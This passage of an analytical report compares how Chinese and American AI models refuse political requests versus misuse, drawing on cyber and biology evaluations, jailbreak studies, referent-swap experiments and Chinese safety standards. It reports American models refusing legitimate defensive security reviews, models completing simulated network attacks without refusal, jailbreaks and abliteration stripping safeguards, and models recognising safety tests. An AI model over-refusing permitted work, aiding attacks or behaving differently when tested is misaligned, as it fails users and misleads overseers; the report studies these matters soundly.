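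Moonshot's models behaved like GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation published in July, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. One of the tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models got through 28.5 steps.

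The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack.

UK AISI's later test, published on 8 December 2026, used better-defended networks. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and needed no jailbreak. On a network with real-time antivirus software and patched machines, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, did so in two of ten. Neither model finished the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of each successful Kimi run at about $42.

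*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release by removing hacking-related data from its training text and exercises, while keeping general coding skills. Like the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, this limits ability and not willingness, so it is unsurprising that the model never refused in UK AISI's test. But its success in that test shows that it kept considerable hacking ability.

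### How harmful the missing refusals are

Refusing dual-use hacking tasks can hinder defensive security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models declined to help. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar case. Its author's team asked two American coding agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the team's own software for security problems. Both refused, one partway through, and the team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

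Hugging Face distributes open models and the DeepLearning.AI article argues in their favour, so neither is a neutral source. But both cases involve people defending their own systems, and a model cannot easily distinguish them from attackers. Even an instruction to break into a company's network may come from a security firm the company has hired. A refusal rate of zero on such tasks could result from carelessness or from a deliberate decision to serve legitimate users.

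The harm also depends on how good the help is. CAISI used ExploitBench to measure ability rather than refusals, and GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible exploit milestones, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but none of its 41 tasks ended in the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like. The most capable models achieved that in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

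An attacker in mid-2026 would therefore have got less help from a Chinese model that complied than from the best American models without their safeguards. The American models' lead is temporary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

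### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI also asked models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 gave full answers less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail than theirs. This was true with and without a jailbreak. As with hacking, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results measure the models' willingness to help rather than the danger of their answers. A short, accurate answer may be more dangerous than a detailed one that is wrong. Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot judge how many of them a biology student might reasonably ask.

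Models also seem to refuse openly malicious requests more often than ambiguous ones in biology. DeepSeek's V4 was among the models that answered CAISI's sensitive questions more often than GLM-5.2, but V4 Pro refused every direct request about biological threats in FAR.AI's test, which used plainly harmful requests. The comparison is loose because CAISI ran the downloaded weights, while FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own API.

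### Comparing downloaded models with hosted services

CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It used the American models through their public services, with the developers' filters on, including any subject-specific filters. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might have given different results, especially on safeguards.

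The arrangement is reasonable for estimating what a malicious user could get, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer the tested models for download. It is much less suitable for finding out what each developer trained its model to refuse, because a refusal by an American model might come from a filter rather than from training. To measure the full hacking ability of American models, CAISI used versions with the service's filters off "to reduce refusals", so filters evidently cause some refusals.

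CAISI did not alter the safeguards that developers had trained into the models. Users of open-weight models can remove those too, for example through abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

UK AISI's tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro measured how well models could hack. Both tests used American models with safeguards off, so the results don't compare refusals. Claude Mythos 5 completed two attacks, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's public service would have allowed them.

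Running Chinese models through the developer's service gave them little protection in the tests that tried it. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely through DeepSeek's official programming interface, and Faisal writes that UK AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an interface. In DeepSeek's own tests of R1, by contrast, the company's filter stopped most of the unsafe replies that jailbreaks produced. FAR.AI's attacks may have been stronger than the ones DeepSeek used, or DeepSeek may not apply the same filter to its programming interface. Either way, the R1 result does not reliably show what V4 Pro's interface blocks.

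### Self-harm

These results neither support nor contradict the claim that Chinese models readily help with self-harm, because the tests did not cover self-harm. CAISI tested safeguards on hacking and biology, and FAR.AI tested DeepSeek on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) notes more generally that evaluations covering only one kind of threat leave it unclear whether models have become safer overall.

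Results on weapons requests are a particularly poor guide to how models handle self-harm requests, because the person asking about self-harm is usually the one in danger. A flat refusal may withhold dangerous information and still be a bad reply, since a better one would also respond to the person's distress and suggest where to find help. Depending on the scoring, such a reply could count as a refusal, partial compliance or deflection. A fair comparison between Chinese and Western models would have to score separately whether a reply gives dangerous information and whether it offers support. It would also have to test both single questions and long conversations, since people in distress may not state their intentions as openly as in CAISI's 30 requests.

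DeepSeek's filter standards covered self-harm, so the company intended its service to restrict the subject. The 2025 tests of R1 do not show whether the model did so, because neither R1's overall rate of unsafe replies nor Zhang and colleagues' refusal rate measures how it handled self-harm requests.

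## How to test whether the two kinds of refusal differ

People who say that Chinese models refuse politics but help with misuse may mean any of three things:

- A Chinese model refuses political requests more often than misuse requests.
- Chinese models refuse political requests more often than American models do.
- The gap between Chinese and American models is larger for political requests than for misuse requests.

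One of these can be true while the others are false. For example, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions more often than American models did, but they did not test misuse requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused direct misuse requests more often than political questions, the opposite of what the popular claim implies for a single model.

### Comparing the gaps

Testing whether the gap is larger for politics takes four refusal rates:

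(Chinese political refusal − American political refusal) − (Chinese misuse refusal − American misuse refusal)

Statisticians call the result a difference-in-differences. General caution cancels out of it. If Chinese models refused every kind of request 10 points more often than American models, both brackets would equal 10 and the result would be zero. A positive result means Chinese models are stricter on politics, relative to American models, than they are on misuse.

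The result does not show where the difference comes from. Here are two invented sets of refusal rates:

| Invented example | Politics: Chinese | Politics: American | Misuse: Chinese | Misuse: American | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict on politics | 60% | 10% | 90% | 90% | (60 − 10) − (90 − 90) = 50 |
| Lax on misuse | 10% | 10% | 40% | 90% | (10 − 10) − (40 − 90) = 50 |

Both examples give 50 points, and in both, Chinese models refuse misuse requests more often than political ones. In the "strict on politics" example, Chinese models are as careful about misuse as American ones, and the whole difference comes from political restrictions. In the "lax on misuse" example, Chinese and American models treat politics identically, and the whole difference comes from weak misuse refusals. A government worried about bioweapons would care about the second example but have little reason to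 care about the first. A study that reports only the total doesn't show which of the two it found.

The result also depends on the choice of misuse requests. If they are so openly malicious that every model refuses nearly all of them, the misuse gap will be close to zero even if the models would differ on harder cases. GLM-5.2's misuse refusal rate, for example, could be high or zero depending on which CAISI test is used.

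### Why published figures cannot simply be subtracted

The best-known official comparison of Chinese and American models seems to provide the needed data on both misuse and political topics. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

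It is tempting to read this as weak misuse refusals alongside strong political ones. But neither figure is a refusal rate for direct requests.

The 94% figure measures compliance under a jailbreak, which poorly predicts how a model handles the same requests asked plainly. Struppek and colleagues got opposite results for V4 Pro with and without the jailbreak.

Subtracting a compliance rate from 100% does not give the refusal rate, because some replies neither refuse nor help. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), a research agent called DrugAgent gave harmful help with 1.3% of explicitly harmful requests on average and refused only 8.7%.

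The political figure, "four times as many", is a ratio, so it could describe 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying numbers. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, the gap is only two or three percentage points.

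These figures, like CAISI's later scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, measure how often models repeat Party narratives, not how often they refuse. A model that refused every political question without comment would presumably look uncensored on this measure. CAISI used more questions when it tested Kimi and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable.

Figures from different studies may also describe different versions of a model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but those of a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on American politics. If one study measures political refusals through DeepSeek's service and another measures misuse refusals through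 Amazon's, the difference between their results may come from the hosting.

Scoring is another difficulty, because automated judges recognise some things better than others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared judges' scores for the same replies and found that they agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether borderline replies gave harmful help (0.36). For political replies, Frank (2026) found in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that AI judges reported two to three times as much evasion as human raters did.

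Refusals are fairly easy to count, but a falling count does not mean that a model has become more open. Frank found that political refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations of one model family, while the answers moved to the top of a scale measuring how closely they followed the Party's narrative. The formula counts only refusals, so this change would register as the end of a political restriction.

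### Harmful political requests and ordinary misuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these problems by putting both kinds of request to the same models, directly and in the same language, and scoring all the replies by the same rules. Its main comparison covers four Chinese and four American models.

The political requests were adapted from the Dictatorship Eval, a set of prompts by Andrew Hall that tests whether models will help a would-be autocrat. Their subjects include military coups, election manipulation, surveillance, ethnic persecution and the suppression of opponents. The misuse requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions from 2023, and cover subjects such as cybercrime, harassment, illegal goods, and chemical and biological harm. Each set has 58 requests, selected so that the two sets were about equally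 severe overall.

These are the refusal rates in English:

| Model | Political requests | Misuse requests |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 96.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% |
| **Chinese average** | **88.8%** | **100%** |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% |
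| **American average** | **64.7%** | **94.3%** |

The difference-in-differences is (88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3), or 18.4 points. This appears to support the claim that the gap is larger for politics. But every Chinese model refused misuse requests more often than political ones, which contradicts the claim that these models restrict political requests more than misuse requests.

The 18.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. A permutation test checked this by shuffling the labels. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models Chinese, and if nationality made no difference, each would be equally likely to produce a large gap. About a quarter of them produced a gap at least as large as the real labels did (p = 0.243). With only eight models, a difference would have to be very consistent to be statistically significant.

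The result also depends heavily on two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The gap is 18.4 points with both included, 16.8 without GPT-4o, about 7 without Gemini, and −0.9 without either. As the table shows, the remaining American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, together refused 88.8% of the political requests, the same as the Chinese average. The 18.4 points therefore reflect the spread among American models at least as much as a difference between the countries. Still, leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini is not a fair way to estimate the true gap, because they are the most permissive American models and differ most from the Chinese ones.

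More fundamentally, this comparison cannot settle the popular claim because its political requests were harmful. A model that refuses to help plan a coup is preventing misuse, and most critics of Chinese censorship would want it to refuse. The test in effect compares two kinds of misuse refusal, and Gemini's 20.7% looks more like a safety weakness than political openness. To find out whether Chinese models restrict politics as such, researchers need to test them with harmless political requests.

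### Changing only the country

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues used requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with a lawful, non-violent political activity, such as a petition about a minimum-wage policy or an opinion article about pension reform. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the cities and government named. One version might mention Guangzhou and Wuhan, another Lyon and Marseille, and the third the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. This is a *referent swap*, a test that changes only the country named in a request and measures how the refusal rate changes.

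Each model received 72 requests about each kind of place, in English. Liu and colleagues also tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B:

| Models | Refused: China | Refused: a foreign democracy | Refused: a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

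The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 points higher when the request concerned China. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution cannot explain the difference. A tendency to refuse requests that name a place cannot explain it either, because the models treated real foreign cities and invented ones about the same.

In one example, Kimi gave a user a detailed framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers used Chinese cities instead, it wrote about citizens' right to express opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointed the user to official channels. That reply counts as a deflection under this report's definitions. Liu and colleagues counted such replies as refusals if they gave none of the requested help, so their refusal rates cover a somewhat broader range of replies than those in earlier sections.

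The scoring is unlikely to have created the effect. Two AI reviewers classified every reply, and human coders then checked a sample of 480 replies without seeing the AI labels. In the human-coded sample, the refusal rates were 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries, so the gap was slightly smaller but still large.

Doubao raises the Chinese average because it refused 61.1% of the requests about foreign democracies, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen each refused 11 to 13%. Doubao therefore restricts requests about political activity in general, and those about China even more, whereas the other three mostly restrict requests about China.

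American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of requests about it and none about foreign democracies. The published totals imply that they refused about 45% of requests to organise lawful political activity in China, but hardly ever refused to help write an article about Chinese policy. One possible reason is user safety, since organising a protest is riskier in Beijing than in Toronto. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals.

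Frank used a looser version of the same idea and found no such effect in American models. The test paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with prompts about comparable events elsewhere, matching the Tiananmen killings, for example, with the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 46 models screened, only a few Chinese ones treated the paired prompts differently, and no leading Western model did. The two studies are compatible if American models discuss Chinese politics freely but are less likely to help people take part in it. The Oversight Board's experiment with protest flyers is consistent with this explanation.

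Frank's study also shows that small tests can mislead. In a first screen with eight prompts per condition, many models seemed to treat the two sides differently, but most of those effects disappeared when Frank used 32 per condition.

Combining Liu and colleagues' two experiments gives a rough answer to the question their misuse comparison could not settle. Both experiments asked the same eight models directly in English and applied the same scoring rules. With the refusal rates for lawful activity in China as the political half of the calculation, the result is (86.1 − 22.9) − (100 − 94.3), or 57.5 points. Nearly all of this comes from political refusals, as in the invented "strict on politics" example.

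This is the best available evidence that Chinese and American models differ more in how often they refuse political requests than in how often they refuse misuse, but the calculation is rough. The two sets of requests differ in length and style. Developers have also had since 2023 to train their models on AdvBench or similar collections, so the refusal rates for misuse are probably higher than they would be for unfamiliar requests. The Chinese models still refused misuse requests more often than political ones (100% against 86.1%). That order could reverse for dual-use hacking tasks, which several Chinese models have never refused in tests.

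### Organising and criticising

The same experiment tested which kinds of political activity trigger refusals. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action. If models refuse requests on a similar basis, they should refuse requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the activity supports the government.

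On average, the Chinese models did. They refused 59.7% of requests to organise something and 32.6% of requests for solo work such as writing an article. These rates cover all three kinds of place:

| Request to Chinese models | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Solo research or writing | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise a pro-government event more often than they refused to help write an article against the government. Organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, and opposing the government raised it by 15. But the refusals were less selective than the censorship that King and co-authors described, because the models also refused 41.7% of requests that only criticised a policy.

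Averages are misleading here too. Organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points, Qwen's by 42 and Kimi's by only 19, and barely changed DeepSeek's (−2). DeepSeek refused 90.3% of all requests about China, so it had little room to become stricter about organising there. DeepSeek's refusals depended mainly on the country, while Doubao's depended more on the activity.

The Chinese models may refuse requests about organising partly for reasons unrelated to politics. When asked for help with community activities that had no political content, they refused the organising versions about 8 points more often than the solo ones. The gap was about 19 points larger for political requests. This difference was statistically significant after allowing for variation between topics (p = 0.037) but not after allowing for variation between the four models (p = 0.26), so it is uncertain whether other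 Chinese models would show the same pattern.

American models also refused more often when a request involved organising, by 14.5 points overall. The increase was about 7 points when the activity supported the government and about 22 when it opposed the government. The Chinese models' increase was similar in both cases, though slightly larger for pro-government activity.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the Chinese models refused harmless criticism because they misclassified it as organising. They gave the models the same requests in Chinese and asked only for a label saying whether each involved mobilising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled critical articles and similar tasks as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so they could distinguish criticism from organising even though they sometimes refused the criticism anyway. Doubao refused to label requests to organise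 political activity in China 61 of 72 times, and these made up almost all of its refusals to label.

### Testing in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the referent swap in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 to 18.4 points. (Their misuse comparison also gave 18.4 points, by coincidence.) The effect of organising stayed about the same.

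Part of the reason is that the Chinese models more often withheld help without refusing. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers gave only part of the help requested and were heavily qualified or redirected the user, compared with about 2% in English. These answers did not count as refusals, but when the researchers counted them as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose to 32.3 points.

That is still only about half the gap in English, so deflection does not fully explain the change. The models may have refused less about China in Chinese, or more about other countries, but we cannot tell which without the separate rates for China and the other countries. Liu and colleagues also describe the scoring of the Chinese replies as preliminary. The result does establish that a test that counts only refusals will miss more of the political restriction in Chinese than in English.

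### How easily the refusals give way

Liu and colleagues also attacked political refusals with an automated program that tried up to 64 prompts per request. In English, it eventually got the Chinese models to provide the forbidden help in 74.5% of the cases they had at first refused. The figure was 40.7% for the American models, but they varied enormously:

| Model | Refusals overcome, in English |
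|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.6% |
| Doubao | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% |

A high refusal rate did not guarantee robust refusals. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% of the harmful political requests in the misuse comparison, but most of its refusals failed under attack. Gemini refused only 20.7%, but most of its refusals withstood attack.

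The attacked requests again came from the would-be autocrat's side and covered subjects such as coups and ethnic persecution, not lawful petitions or the history of Tiananmen, so these figures should not be read as evidence about censorship. They also do not show whether political refusals are more or less durable than misuse refusals, because Liu and colleagues did not run the same attacks on misuse requests.

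The rates also depend on the attack and the language. DeepSeek's fell from 87.5% in English to 26.6% in French. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* cites a report by Neo Research, a safety-testing company in Singapore, that Kimi K2.6 resisted a widely known jailbreak about three years old. But the stronger search used by Liu and colleagues overcame nearly three quarters of the same model's refusals.

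### Telling censorship from safety

A referent swap compares refusals across countries. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of determining whether a model's refusals of political requests are censorship or a reasonable response to possible harm.

The paper treats censorship as a type of refusal caused by the political sensitivity of the subject. It leaves out "soft" censorship because that involves no refusal. Half of its 3,600 political prompts are based on tweets that governments or the platform had removed. The other half adapt Webster's prompts about China to cover the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel as well.

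Yadav and colleagues separate the two kinds of refusal by removing the instruction from each prompt and keeping the subject. They use GPT-4o to pick out the prompt's topics and put them into a harmless question of the form "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" If a model refuses the original prompt but accepts the harmless question, they attribute the original refusal to the instruction. If it also refuses the harmless question, they count that as censorship.

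The results for the seven models they tested were:

| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 actively censor, but the evidence against Llama is weak. Llama gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 87% of the harmless questions, and the refusal rate leaves those replies out. Refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies.

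The DeepSeek model tested is Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. The original Llama refused more of the explicit prompts than the DeepSeek version did (32.5% against 25.8%) but far fewer of the harmless questions (0.9% against 11.8%). Training on R1's output seems to have made the model more willing to follow political instructions but less willing to discuss certain subjects. However, the prompts cover many countries, and the overall rates do not show which subjects the model avoided. Qwen, the other Chinese model, refused fewer harmless questions than GPT-4o did.

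The definition may misclassify refusals of requests that are both political and practical. One prompt in the dataset asks for a plan that would let American protesters regroup if the authorities arrest or detain their leaders. Suppose a model refuses to write the plan but agrees to answer questions about protests. By Yadav and colleagues' test, this is a safety refusal. That label might be right if the model refused because the plan could contribute to a riot. But the protest could just as well be lawful, in which case the model is withholding help with ordinary political activity.

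Changing the country in the request would help to show whether a refusal is political. A plan for protesters in Chicago carries the same stated risk of violence as one for protesters in Shanghai, so a model that writes only the first is probably refusing the second because of its politics. Kimi's replies about petitions show that this could realistically happen. Kimi wrote about citizens' rights in China and withheld only the practical help, so it might well have accepted a general question about petitions. Yadav and colleagues' test would then have found no censorship, even though changing the country reveals an obvious double standard.

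The test can also make the opposite error and count a misuse refusal as censorship. This can happen when the topic taken from a prompt is itself dangerous, such as how to make a bomb for a political attack, because a model may sensibly refuse even to take questions about it.

A referent swap also has a limitation, in that it cannot detect a model that refuses to discuss protest in any country, because the refusal rate would be the same for all of them. Yadav and colleagues' harmless question would detect that model. Using both tests on the same requests would therefore be more informative than either alone, though neither shows why a developer wanted the refusal.

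### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it does with ordinary users. In June 2026, Neo Research reported that several Chinese models could recognise when someone was testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The company found that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Its founder, Clement Neo, warned that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model after release.

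The Next Web reports scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest of any model tested, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

In this test, Neo Research used fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, in which something threatens a model's goals or continued operation. The scores show that models may notice an artificial situation, but the test did not measure refusals, so it does not show that models refuse more when they notice.

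*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) comes closer to measuring that effect, using Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. The researchers compared the model's behavior when its written reasoning contained a remark about being tested with its behavior when they cut the remark out. In the cleanest comparison, a remark that treated the situation as a safety test raised the refusal rate by about 3.9 points. A remark that treated it as a test of ability made no significant difference. The paper cautions that cutting out single remarks is not a clean test of cause and effect, because the model can make a similar remark later in its reasoning.

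A four-point effect could not account for the 62-point difference in the referent swap, but it would matter more for small gaps, such as the 5.7 points between Chinese and American misuse refusals in Liu and colleagues' study. It could also bias the formula, because the effect of awareness of being tested cancels out only if it is equal for all four refusal rates. A blunt request for malware looks much more like a test than a citizen's request for help with a petition, so awareness would probably inflate misuse refusals more than political ones. If American models are also better at spotting tests, their misuse refusals would be the most inflated, and the formula would overstate how much stricter Chinese models are on politics than on misuse.

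Liu and colleagues ran their models with written reasoning switched off, which removes the most visible sign that a model has recognised a test, but the models may still have recognised one. Modelling the requests on real conversations would make this less likely. Convincing requests are easier to write about petitions than about weapons, and those about weapons are also more dangerous to publish.

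## What Chinese rules require a model to refuse

Chinese rules are much more specific about restricting political content than about refusing help with weapons or hacking. The national safety standard requires a model to refuse 95% of the questions in a test bank, which must cover subversion and separatism but need not cover biological weapons or malicious code. The standard also limits how often a model may refuse other questions, including some about Chinese politics, which gives developers a reason to train models to answer with the official line.

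### The Interim Measures

The main binding rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface.

Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars them from producing content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information", requires companies to prevent discrimination, and forbids them to endanger other people's physical or psychological well-being.

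The Measures ban certain outputs without mentioning refusals, so a company can comply by making its model refuse, deflect or give the official line, or by filtering the replies. Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of whatever its service generates. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

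Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The phrase is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Pan and Xu cite CAC statistics showing that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

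The Measures set no fines of their own, and Article 21 leaves most penalties to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

From April to July 2025, the CAC used its powers to change how companies restrict political content, in a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology". According to the CAC's public report, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources of training data and set strict rules for collecting web pages. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, improved their systems for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

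Pan and Xu also quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that CAC teams audited Chinese models for high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. An appropriate response need not be a refusal, so a model could presumably pass the audit by giving the official line. The passages Pan and Xu quote describe corrections, not punishments, and the account of the campaign comes from the regulator.

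### How the standard measures compliance

Article 4 gives companies no way to measure whether a model complies. TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied one in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Companies were to use its methods to assess their services and submit the results when they filed with the regulator.

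Its successor is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing process. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it.

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups. The table shows how many questions about each group a company's test banks must contain, calculated from the minimum for each risk:

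| Group | Risks | Examples | Content questions | Must-refuse questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 400 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 | 0 |
| Violating others' rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | 140 | 0 |
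| Unsuitable for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information | 40 | 0 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 content questions and 340 must-refuse questions. The content bank must have at least 2,000 questions and the must-refuse bank at least 500, and the company chooses the remaining questions. A third bank contains at least 500 questions that the model must answer.

The company then runs three tests:

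- **Content:** It draws at least 1,000 questions from the content bank. At least 90% of the replies must contain none of the 31 risks.
- **Must refuse:** It draws at least 300 questions from the must-refuse bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- **Must answer:** It draws at least 300 questions from the must-answer bank. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

Companies write these questions themselves and should update the question banks at least once a month. Under the 2024 document, they could also carry out the whole assessment in-house if the people responsible signed the report. Two companies could therefore test the same model and get different results. The 2025 standard adds that the banks must cover every language the service supports, so a chatbot that offers English has to pass in English too.

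A filter that deletes bad replies should not help a company pass the content test. The standard applies the 90% threshold to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's output before any other processing, so the company has to change what the model itself produces, for example through post-training.

The standard also applies to training data. Companies may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category mainly means the first 29 risks, none of which mentions biological weapons. Companies must then filter all the training data, and at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean.

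The political emphasis is even stronger in the keyword lists used for filtering and checks. A company's list should contain at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups of risks have no minimum.

In the 2025 standard, the 90% threshold is a requirement in the main text, but the 95% and 5% thresholds appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires only that models refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. Under the 2024 document, a company that missed a threshold could still submit its report with an explanation and a plan for improvement, and the report would conclude that the service partially met the requirements. Neither document specifies whether the regulator would accept such a filing.

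### Political questions that a model must answer

The must-answer bank includes political subjects. It must have at least 20 questions of each of 13 types. Nine of these concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying in its service. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything to do with Chinese politics. Suppose a bank of 500 questions contains the minimum of 20 on each of China's system, image, ethnicity, history and heroic martyrs. Together they make up 100 questions, or a fifth of the bank, so a sample of 300 would contain about 60 of them. Here is how three invented models would do on 300 questions from each refusal bank:

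| Invented model | Must-refuse questions refused | Must-answer questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Passes both |
| Refuses all five political types | 300 (100%) | 60 (20%) | Fails must-answer |
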